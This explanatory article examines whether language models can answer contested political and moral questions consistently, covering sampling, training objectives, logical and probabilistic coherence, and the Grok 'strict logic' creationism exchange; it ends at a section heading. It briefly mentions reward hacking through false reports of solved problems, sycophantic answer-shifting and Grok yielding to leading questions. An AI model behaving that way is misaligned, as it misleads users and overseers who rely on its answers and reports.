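# Can language models be made to answer contested questions consistently? Logic, training objectives and their limits

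## How a language model answers, and what makes answers consistent

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It answers a question by producing text piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation. People regularly ask these assistants contested questions about politics, morals and law, on which informed people disagree because of values, disputed evidence or the meaning of a word. "Should the state punish incitement?" is a contested question. So is "Was this speech incitement?", which is also a definitional question because its answer depends on how one defines "incitement".

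Many people assume that a computer program must be logical, and infer that an AI cannot hold contradictory positions on contested questions or learn to give incoherent answers. Whether they are right depends on how a language model produces answers and what makes those answers consistent with one another.

### Predicting and sampling text

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

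loss = −log p(actual next token | text so far)

Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over a very large body of text. This first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes pretraining as by far the largest stage, in which the model acquires most of its general capabilities.

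A model that learns perfectly under this loss reproduces the disagreements in its training text. Suppose that a question appears in the text 100 times, followed 60 times by "yes" and 40 times by "no". If the model gives "yes" probability p and "no" probability 1 − p, its average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. Settling on one answer would increase the loss. A philosophical paper, *Are language models rational?* (2024), uses this to object to demanding coherence from models at all. It argues that because the training text is generally incoherent, a model that captures it properly should be incoherent too. The objection is strongest for base models, which are trained only to match the text, whereas developers train assistants further for other objectives.

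Software produces an answer by drawing one token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. This process, called sampling, can by itself produce opposite answers to the same question. If a model answers yes with probability 0.6 and no with probability 0.4, two people who ask independently get opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and ten people all get the same answer with probability of about 0.006. Disagreement falls as the model favors one answer more strongly. Two samples differ with probability 0.18 if the model answers yes nine times in ten, and 0.02 if it does so 99 times in a hundred. The 0.6 is a frequency of outputs and need not match the confidence the model would report if asked.

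Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how tokens are sampled, reduces this variation by favoring the more probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the model in the example would always answer yes. But the temperature doesn't change the model's underlying probabilities, and at temperature 0 a rewording that lowers the probability of yes from 0.55 to 0.45 changes every answer from yes to no.

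Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text in practice. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Thinking Machines traced the variation to the way servers group requests. The size of a group changes with the load on the server, which changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers and slightly alters the sums. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical. The two birthplaces are compatible, since Queens is part of New York City. Two answers can likewise differ in wording but express the same stance, meaning the same position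 on the question.

### Further training and instructions

A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on chosen examples or rewards. To fine-tune on examples, they collect prompts with good answers and, as *Controllable AI* puts it, continue the same likelihood loss on those answers, which take the place of web text. One base model can be fine-tuned into several assistants. *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of models with published training data, includes a "Think" version, which writes out intermediate reasoning, and an "Instruct" version, which replies more briefly and directly, both built on the same base model.

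When a model is trained on rewards, it generates its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number R, and training changes the parameters to raise the expected value of R. Where a task has a checkable solution, a program can do the scoring. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose reinforcement learning used only rewards of this sort, because every prompt in the data had an unambiguous check. For open-ended prompts such as "Should the state punish incitement?", which have no such check, developers usually turn to a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers from people's or another model's judgments. In the standard procedure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the fine-tuned model generates several responses to a prompt, people rank or compare them, and the reward model learns to predict which response they preferred.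 Training then optimises the language model against the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers use a reward model because properties such as safety, politeness and tone are hard to specify as a single correct response.

A system prompt changes a model's answers without any training. It is text that a company places before the user's message to set the assistant's role, tone or limits, and the model's probabilities depend on it as they do on any other input. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks these messages by authority, so OpenAI's own system messages override those of developers who build products on its models, and developers' messages override users'. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this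 ranking fundamentally unchanged. Users typically do not see the higher-ranking messages. Two people who type the same question into two products may therefore give the same model different inputs, so opposite replies do not by themselves show that the model is erratic.

### Why nothing here rewards consistency

Each of these objectives is a sum or an average of many small terms. What goes into a single term is as follows.

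| Training step | What one term of the objective contains |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | One token and the text before it |
| Fine-tuning on examples | One prompt and one chosen answer to it |
| Training the reward model | One prompt and competing answers to it |
| Training on rewards | One prompt, one generated answer and its score |

No term in the training objective includes answers to two different questions. The reward model is trained on comparisons, but only between answers to the same prompt. If a model gets a high score for its answer to "Should the state ever punish speech?" and another for its answer to "Should the state punish incitement?", both scores stay the same whether or not the answers are consistent.

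Consistency can still arise as a by-product of training. All answers come from the same parameters, so training on one question also shifts the answers to related ones. True statements never contradict each other, so training that makes factual answers more accurate tends to make them more consistent. Within a single conversation, the model predicts each reply from text that includes its earlier replies, and writers do not often contradict themselves from one sentence to the next, which also favors consistency. A reward model can also give a lower score to an answer that contradicts itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, added a reward-model stage partly because none of its earlier stages explicitly evaluated the final response for harmful or incoherent content. None of this penalizes contradictions between separate conversations, and to do that developers have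 to add an objective that compares answers.

### Contradiction, entailment and joint consistency

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true. Statement A entails statement B when A cannot be true without B also being true, which is the same as A contradicting the denial of B. A set of statements is jointly consistent, or logically consistent, when all of them can be true together. For statements about what someone should do, "true" can be read as "correct", and the definitions apply even if people disagree about which statements are correct.

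The simplest test for contradiction is to ask a question and its negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) does this for inferences: if a conclusion is valid, the model should answer yes when asked whether it holds and no when asked whether it fails to hold. A question of the form "Is it not correct that…?" can prompt agreement with the questioner, and models are prone to sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. A tester may then mistake a reaction to the phrasing for a contradiction about the subject. The benchmark therefore also uses the more symmetrical pair "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?".

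Testing statements two at a time is not enough, however. Consider these three:

1. The state should never punish speech.
2. Incitement is speech.
3. The state should punish incitement.

Suppose a model tells one user that the state should not punish any speech, another that incitement is speech, and a third that the state should punish incitement. Any two of these statements can be true together. The first and third, for example, are compatible if incitement does not count as speech. But all three cannot be true, because the first two entail that the state should not punish incitement. The model's answers would therefore pass every pairwise check and still be inconsistent. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives an uncontested example in which a model answers yes to two questions that together imply that a sparrow has feet, then answers no when asked whether a sparrow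 has feet.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies this problem in general. It uses the minimal unsatisfiable subset, an inconsistent group of claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The three statements about speech form such a group. The paper shows that for any N of three or more, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the full set is not. In the smallest case, Ann, Ben and Cal each vote yes or no, and the claims are that Ann and Ben voted differently, Ben and Cal voted differently, and Ann and Cal voted differently. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, because there are only two ways to vote.

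In the worst case, the conflict involves every claim in the set. Imagine a ring of switches and one claim for each neighbouring pair, either that the two are in the same position or that they are in opposite positions. The claims are consistent exactly when the number of "opposite" claims is even, so changing any single claim makes a consistent set inconsistent, or the reverse. Checking all but one of the claims therefore can't determine whether the whole set is consistent.

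Checking every subset of a model's answers takes far more work than checking every pair, since twenty answers yield 190 pairs but more than a million subsets. Pairwise checking can also produce false alarms. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out that if one flagged pair is enough to mark the whole set inconsistent, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of statements. If a checker wrongly flags one compatible pair in a hundred and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 190 compatible pairs about 85% of the time.

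Logic also does not determine how to repair an inconsistent set of statements. Dropping any one of the three statements about speech would remove the inconsistency. A person may allow exceptions to free speech, leave incitement unpunished, or define speech so that it excludes incitement. So a developer who wants a consistent model has to choose among substantive positions or train the model to assert fewer of them.

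### Probabilistic coherence

When a model answers with probabilities, consistency requires probabilistic coherence, which means that the probabilities obey the rules of probability theory. The most basic rule for this purpose is that the probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1. Another is that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone.

Betting shows why a violation is a real defect. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a bill will pass and, asked separately, 0.6 that it will not. Someone betting at those odds would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it fails, spending $1.20 to collect one dollar whatever happens. A combination of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for forecasts about stock returns and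 computed the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee by betting against them. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had richer logical relationships. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Because the method does not depend on how the events turned out, the idea is useful for contested questions, where there may be no agreed answer to check against.

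Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that models' probability judgments often break the rules of probability, in systematic ways that resemble human errors. Some philosophers would question whether those rules are the right standard for models. *Are language models rational?* points out that probabilistic coherence is a norm for degrees of belief (credences), and that it is unclear what a language model's credences would be. The stated probabilities are still worth testing because people may act on them, and acting on incoherent probabilities can guarantee a loss whether or not they reflect a belief.

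### Which statements count as the model's own

Judging whether a model's answers are consistent requires first deciding which outputs count as its answers. A model that writes one student an essay for a ban on incitement and another student an essay against it has produced contradictory texts, but it has not taken two stances. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, separates sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, from performative ones, which both parties know do not directly express the speaker's views. Persuasive essays, lists of counterarguments and role-play are performative. Similarly, a model can answer within a framework that is clear from context without endorsing it, so explaining what a tarot card means is not a claim that tarot predicts anything.

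A model's own stance here means the position that the assistant presents as its answer to a sincere question. The term does not imply that the model believes anything. OpenAI describes its models as fine-tuned on conversations in which they play one participant, the assistant.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a user wants one-sided text or the model's own stance. "Write the case for a ban" calls for the first and "Should there be a ban?" for the second, but "Why should there be a ban?" could be either, and a reader may not know which one the reply gives. A system prompt that assigns the assistant a partisan persona causes the same difficulty, especially when the user cannot see it. A fair test of consistency uses direct questions about the model's stance and the same system prompt throughout.

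### Properties that resemble consistency

Stability means taking the same stance when only the wording, order, language or random sample changes. A model that affirmed all three statements about speech in every wording and every sample would be perfectly stable but inconsistent. A model that defends free speech without exception in one conversation and accepts limits on it in the next is unstable, even if it never contradicts itself within either conversation. It counts as inconsistent overall only if the conversations are pooled, so a test should specify whether they are. Measurements can confuse stability with consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether models respect the law of total probability, by which the probability of A must equal the average of its probabilities when B holds and when B does not, weighted by how likely each case is. The study rewords its questions to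 estimate how much of each model's error comes from the rewording, and separates that from the incoherence that persists. Of seven leading models, two were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, and three had persistent incoherence that varied from item to item and that unstable answers cannot explain.

Accuracy is how well answers match the facts. A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always dating a war to the wrong century. A model that answered every question correctly could not contradict itself, but a highly accurate model still can. If a model gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right and researchers ask each question in four equivalent forms, about one question in five would get conflicting answers, assuming the errors are independent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) measured such conflicts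 on template-built logic problems, with yes, no and "cannot be determined" as possible answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, scored 86% for consistency on propositional logic, 84% on conditional fallacies and only 50% on nested negation, where one "not" sits inside another. Calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, is also a form of accuracy. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance and no rain a 70% chance every day is coherent, but badly calibrated if it rains nine days in ten.

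Neutrality means taking no side on a contested question. A model whose answers favour the same side in every free-speech dispute may be consistent, but it is not neutral. A summary can also favour neither side and still be inconsistent, for example by dating the same court ruling to two different years. Neutrality is harder to achieve than it looks because a model's answers can entail a position it never states. If a model answers that the state should never punish speech and that incitement is speech, but gives no answer on whether the state should punish incitement, it has not contradicted itself, but its earlier answers entail that the state should not.

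Even-handedness means treating matching requests from opposing sides alike. A model that never contradicts itself is still not even-handed if it writes a strong essay for one party and refuses the other party's request. A model can also be even-handed but inconsistent, helping both parties equally well while giving contradictory stances when asked for its own. Even-handedness is also distinct from neutrality. A model may state its view of a ban and still write equally good essays for both campaigns, or it may keep its view to itself and write a much better essay for one of them.

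### How "unknown" and "it depends" count

The reply "unknown" can mean that the information given does not settle the question, or that the speaker does not know the answer. The first is a claim about the evidence, so it can contradict other claims. For example, a model contradicts itself if it answers "cannot be determined" when asked whether a conclusion follows from some premises, but "no" when asked whether it is false that the conclusion follows, because the "no" implies that the conclusion does follow. The second is a report about the speaker and is compatible with either answer to the question. It therefore rarely contradicts anything, although it is odd when the speaker's other answers plainly entail a reply. Ignorance expressed as a probability has to be coherent like any other judgment. Probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for not-A are coherent, but 0.5 and 0.7 are not, because the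 two must add up to 1.

An assistant that replies "It depends. The state should punish incitement if violence is likely to follow" has taken a conditional stance. It contradicts itself if it later describes a case in which violence is likely and opposes punishment there. Opposing punishment where violence is unlikely is consistent with its stance, although a scorer who records only "yes" and "no" might count it as a contradiction. An "it depends" that never names what the answer depends on can hardly conflict with anything, so a model could achieve near-perfect consistency by always replying that way. Askell and Carlsmith call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and count them as a breach of honesty.

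Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows why this happens on tests that mark each answer right or wrong. "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score, so the best strategy is never to abstain. Both papers concern questions with a correct answer, but a survey that forces a yes or a no on a contested question has a similar effect, because it makes an uncertain model take a stance that may contradict another of its stances.

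A model's contradiction rate depends on how researchers count abstentions. Suppose they ask a model ten linked pairs of questions, and it contradicts itself on four pairs, answers four consistently and declines to answer the other two. The contradiction rate is 40% if the declined pairs stay in the total and 50% if they are excluded. If the model learns to decline the four contradictory pairs as well, the rate falls to zero under both methods, but the model then answers only four of the ten pairs.

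## The argument that an AI cannot hold contradictory positions

People who say that an AI cannot contradict itself usually argue that computers run on logic, that incompatible instructions drive an AI insane, that capable systems need a coherent picture of the world, or that a chatbot told to be strictly logical reveals its true view. These four arguments fail at different steps, but there is real evidence for one of them.

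### Logical hardware and logical text

The simplest argument starts from the machine:

1. Every operation in a computer is exact and follows the rules of logic.
2. A language model's text results from such operations and nothing else.
3. Whatever results from logical operations alone is itself logical.

It would follow that a model's statements cannot contradict one another.

The first premise is close to true. A processor consists of logic gates, circuits that compute functions such as AND and NOT. Computers round numbers, and this led to the varying answers that Thinking Machines found at temperature 0. But rounding also follows fixed rules, and the argument would fail even if the arithmetic were perfect. The second premise is also true if we count the training text and the user's message as inputs to the operations.

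The argument is flawed because logical operations can produce contradictory text. A two-line program that prints "It is raining" and then "It is not raining" runs without error. Some programs do guarantee logical results, because their designers built them to. A calculator gives correct sums because its designers matched operations on electrical signals to operations on numbers. A proof assistant, which checks formal proofs, accepts only the steps that its rules of inference allow. A language model, by contrast, is designed to assign probabilities to the next token. Even if the hardware computes those probabilities flawlessly, sampling can give two users opposite answers.

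Language models handle the word "not" much less reliably than the circuits they run on handle the NOT operation. A NOT gate turns a 1 into a 0 every time. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models using a dataset of 105,048 examples. It pairs questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any other city would be a suitable answer. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

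These are strange questions, and a person might take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid" anyway, so the rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use. To explain the errors, Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the open models. They found that a negation weakens the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that promote a favoured alternative, such as Paris. When the original answer had strong support, the suppression was often too weak to overturn it, so models tended to repeat the answers they were most confident about. A language model's response to "not" is therefore a learned tendency that varies in strength, even though the model runs on reliable logic gates.

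### Incompatible axioms and HAL

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, put forward a different argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe. Musk warned against making AI "politically correct", which Musk explained as programming it to lie or to have "axioms that are incompatible". The result, in Musk's words: "I think you can make it go insane and do terrible things." Musk did not spell out the steps, but the argument about axioms needs something like these:

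1. Developers can give an AI incompatible axioms.
2. The AI draws conclusions from its axioms.
3. Incompatible axioms lead to arbitrary conclusions.
4. The AI acts on the conclusions it draws.

This is a warning about consequences. Its first premise is that developers can train a model to hold contradictory positions, which many people who repeat the argument deny.

The strongest support for the third premise is the principle of explosion, a theorem of classical logic by which everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone accepts both "incitement is speech" and "incitement is not speech". The first implies that either incitement is speech or the moon is made of cheese, because an "either… or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. But the second rules out the part about speech, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same steps work for any other conclusion.

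If a user adds contradictory axioms to a proof assistant, explosion means that the software will accept a proof of any statement, so its approval becomes worthless. A language model works differently. It continues text with the tokens that its training made probable, rather than storing its stances as axioms and asserting whatever they entail. People often contradict themselves but rarely go on to assert arbitrary claims, such as that the moon is made of cheese, so training on their writing should not make a model do so either. A model can write out the derivation above and still correctly state what the moon is made of in its next reply. Even a system that did reason from axioms could avoid the problem by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything.

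Musk's example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to open the pod bay doors. On Musk's reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith and to keep them from learning what it was, and concluded that it had to take them there dead. That plan obeys both orders, so the orders were compatible and HAL's reasoning from them was coherent. HAL lacked an overriding order to keep the crew alive. If Musk's reading is right, the film illustrates the danger of an AI consistently pursuing incomplete instructions, which is different from the danger of incompatible axioms.

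Musk concluded that people should not make an AI lie. Lying differs from holding incompatible axioms, because a liar's beliefs can be consistent with each other and conflict only with what the liar says. Patel replied that the problem was more general than politics. Most of the computation in training goes into solving problems, and a model can earn rewards by falsely reporting that it has solved one. This is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. A model could learn this kind of dishonesty without being given any contradictory instructions.

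A weaker version of Musk's claim survives these objections. Training a model to assert things that conflict with the rest of what it has learned might also make its behaviour worse in other areas. Experiments in which narrow retraining led to broad misbehaviour give this some support, and perhaps Grok's run of antisemitic posts in July 2025 does too. But this is a claim about how training generalises, and the principle of explosion is not evidence for it.

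### Capability and a coherent picture of the world

The argument with the most evidence behind it concerns what happens as models improve:

1. A highly capable system needs an accurate picture of the world.
2. Contradictions make that picture less accurate, so training squeezes them out as systems improve.
3. A system's stances on contested questions are part of the picture.

A sufficiently capable model would then have no contradictory stances left. The first two premises are plausible for matters of fact, since true statements never conflict. For values, the main evidence comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders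 and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

They then tested whether a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, could account for the choices. In their version each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time. The fit improved as models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later repeated the procedure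 with seven newer models on religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting.

This is good evidence that models' choices have a stable structure, but it falls well short of showing that their stances agree with one another. *Utility Engineering* contains a counterexample. It calculates from GPT-4o's forced choices that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but notes that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o a rating scale for each pair of countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale that forced a preference, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The forced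 choices may reflect a hidden bias or a habit of breaking ties, but in either case the coherent ranking depends on how the question is asked.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the ranking itself more severely. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers version 5 to version 4 should choose version 5 over any unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses version 4. Asked directly which of two versions was better, the models agreed with the ladder 97% of the time. But in the comparisons with unrelated statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences were free of reversals, averaged over 16 model configurations. Religion and personal freedom were among the weakest topics. The table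 gives the percentage of sequences without a reversal for the models tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Larger models were not reliably better, since the mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full model in both conditions. Reasoning helped five of the six models. Most sequences rose overall, but a single small dip is enough to fail one. A model that always picks the outside statement passes, because its line is flat. The test may therefore overstate how well Opus 4.6 did, since its choices changed little from one step of a ladder to the next.

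Preferences expressed as amounts of money have the same weakness. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, swapping the second for the first should be worth $10 to them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for such estimates and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. Models also do not always act on the preferences they state. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the utilities it fitted and the models' behaviour, and in *Utility Engineering* the largest models gave their highest-utility option in a little over 60% of free-form answers.

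*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against the idea that greater capability removes inconsistency everywhere. It splits a model's error into bias, which recurs every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next, and defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model can therefore become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. If its error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, its incoherence rises from 25% to 60%. As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Errors were also more incoherent when models had reasoned for longer. The measure concerns stability on tasks with a known target, so it does not show how often models contradict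 themselves about politics.

A model can have an accurate and consistent picture of a divided public, including how many people take each side and the reasons they give, and still produce either answer to a contested question. This is a problem for the premise that stances belong to a model's picture of the world. The model faces no penalty from the world for telling one user yes and another no, whereas an engineer who used two different values for the strength of a beam would. Even where preferences are coherent, developers can change them. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

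### "Strict logic" and the true view

The last of the four arguments appeals to conversations that anyone can have with a chatbot:

1. A chatbot's usual answers reflect its makers' bias or defer to consensus.
2. An instruction to use strict logic removes that influence and adds nothing of its own.

If an AI cannot hold contradictory positions, the argument goes, the answer it gives when told to use strict logic must be its true view. In August 2025 Calvin Smith, the head of the creationist organisation Answers in Genesis Canada, published a widely shared example, a conversation with Grok 4 about the origin of life. Smith asked Grok to use only "strict logic, mathematical probability, and observational science". Grok answered that evolution was effectively impossible and endorsed a purposeful designer. When Smith asked how it would answer a first-time user, Grok gave the scientific consensus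 that life arose from non-living matter and diversified by natural selection. Claussen (2025), in *When Pressed On Strict Logic, AI Admits Evolution Is 'Effectively Impossible'*, presented the conversation as showing what lies behind the programmers' bias.

The exchange cannot support the argument, whatever one thinks about creation, because Smith's instruction and questions supplied the premises. In another episode of the series, transcribed in Coconote's *Geology Principles and Fossilization*, Smith told Grok to avoid "consensus science" on the grounds that it is sometimes wrong, and to answer yes or no where possible. If he used similar wording in the other episodes, the instruction excluded one source of premises and his questions supplied others.

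According to Christian Daily's *Apologist’s Grok 4 AI 'origin of life' experiment*, Smith asked Grok for the odds that a working gene of about 1,000 DNA letters would emerge randomly through mutation, and Grok put them at one in 10^600. DNA has four letters, and 4^1000 is about 10^602, so Grok's figure is close to the chance of drawing one particular sequence in a single random draw. It assumes that only one sequence would work and that all of its letters fall into place together. Evolutionary biologists propose gradual change under natural selection, so they can accept the arithmetic and reject the assumptions behind it. Grok added that no known mechanism preserves unfinished genes, but that is a claim about biology, which logic cannot establish. Logic shows only that someone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion can give up a premise instead.

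Many of the questions were also leading. Smith summed up one series by asking whether Grok was admitting that evolution was mathematically impossible, and Grok answered yes. Each such answer became part of the text from which the model predicted the next one, so early concessions made later ones more likely. When Smith asked why its usual answer was different, Grok replied that his parameters had "forced a deeper analysis". Grok generated that explanation in the same conversation and under the same instruction, so it is not independent evidence of how the model works. The answer "for a first-time user" also came from that conversation, so it was an imitation of a default answer.

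Defenders of the exchange point out that other people have reproduced it. That shows that the questions reliably lead to these answers. To show that "strict logic" removes bias, someone would have to use the same instruction with questions built on the opposing side's premises and still reach the same conclusion. In a forum thread, *Discussion with Grok on the Scientific Evidence for a Creator*, one participant argued instead that chatbots may flatter users about politics but check claims about established science against their knowledge, which is why nobody can get one to agree that the earth is flat. Models do resist some claims more than others, but that resistance comes from training and varies by degree. Another participant replied that they had seen Grok praise an obviously nonsensical argument for God.

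Smith's conclusion was more modest than the headlines. According to Christian Daily, he said the exchange illustrated how programming and the framing of questions influence an AI's answers, and that it was not a proof. That is a fair description. The exchange also undermines the claim that an AI cannot hold contradictory positions, since the same model endorsed opposite positions within one conversation.

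### Proving theorems and agreeing across conversations

A better reason to expect logic from language models is that they now prove major theorems, including some that had been open for decades. Separate software has confirmed many of these proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains that a proof assistant can check the logic of an argument written in a suitable computer syntax, so a mathematician doesn't have to work through every line. These proofs show that models can follow a long chain of reasoning, so it is natural to infer that they would also notice when they contradict themselves about free speech.

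The inference leaves out the checker's role. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a hundred, 500 independent attempts give it a chance above 99% of finding at least one. A proof assistant rejects the failures, and the public sees only the success. On a contested question, the user normally gets the first answer the model produces, and no software compares it with what the model told someone else. A proof assistant could not make that comparison without formal definitions of terms such as "incitement", and people disagree about how to define them. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, makes the related point that many decisions have no provably right answer and depend on whether the assumptions behind them are defensible.

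A proof also holds only relative to its axioms. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and to less in hyperbolic geometry. A model can prove both results without contradicting itself because each proof states which geometry it uses. Similarly, a model can argue for a ban on incitement from one user's premises and against it from another's, with no mistake in either argument. If it presents both conclusions as its own stance without stating the premises, it contradicts itself.

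Tests without a checker show much weaker logic, at least in smaller models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models, most of them open-weight, on 14,320 short problems. A typical problem says that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asks whether he might be there. Because many models lean towards yes or no whatever the question, the researchers scored each model by its competence floor, the lower of its accuracy on items where yes is correct and its accuracy on items where no is correct. A model that always answers yes therefore has a floor of zero. Only nine of the 29 models scored above chance. Rewording the negation in a question, for example from "incorrect" to "not correct", shifted accuracy by as much as 64 percentage points.

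Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, tested entailment more directly. For each of 204 logic problems, they asked models whether the premises entail a conclusion and, separately, whether they entail its negation. Consistent premises cannot entail both, so the researchers recorded a violation whenever a model's probabilities of answering yes to the two questions added up to more than 1. The model with the fewest violations, Qwen2.5-3B, broke this rule on 6% of problems, but it committed to an answer on only 7%. It abstained about as often when the premises settled the question as when they did not. TinyLlama committed to an answer on 79% of problems and broke the rule on every one. The four models in the main test had one to three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about leading systems. Qwen2.5-3B still shows that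 a model can achieve consistency by abstaining.

### Whether a rational believer must be consistent

All four arguments assume that a rational mind is fully consistent. The preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965, casts doubt on that. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes. The author therefore writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Each belief seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true. If the book makes 300 independent claims and the author is 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The author is right to expect an error but has no way of knowing which claim to drop.

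An assistant that answers thousands of questions and warns users that it makes mistakes is in the same position as the author in the preface paradox, so some inconsistency across a very large set of answers is not a sign of irrationality, in a model or in a person. This excuse weakens as the set gets smaller. When n statements cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. For 301 statements, the average doubt per statement need only be about 0.3%. For three statements, such as the earlier trio about speech and incitement, it must be at least a third, so nobody can coherently be 90% sure of all of them. For a statement and its negation, it must be a half. The preface paradox therefore excuses an undetected conflict among hundreds of answers, but not confidently telling one user that the state should punish incitement and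 another that it should not.

Some philosophers reject even the limited excuse. They think the author should believe only that each claim is very probably true, not that it is true. Those beliefs do not conflict with the preface. Likewise, in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "this ticket will probably lose" is true of every ticket, although one will win. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* includes problems of this kind, in which the mistake is to infer from "probably A" and "probably B" that both are probably true together. A model that expressed its actual uncertainty in each answer could therefore admit that it makes mistakes and still be fully consistent.

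## How consistent models are on contested questions

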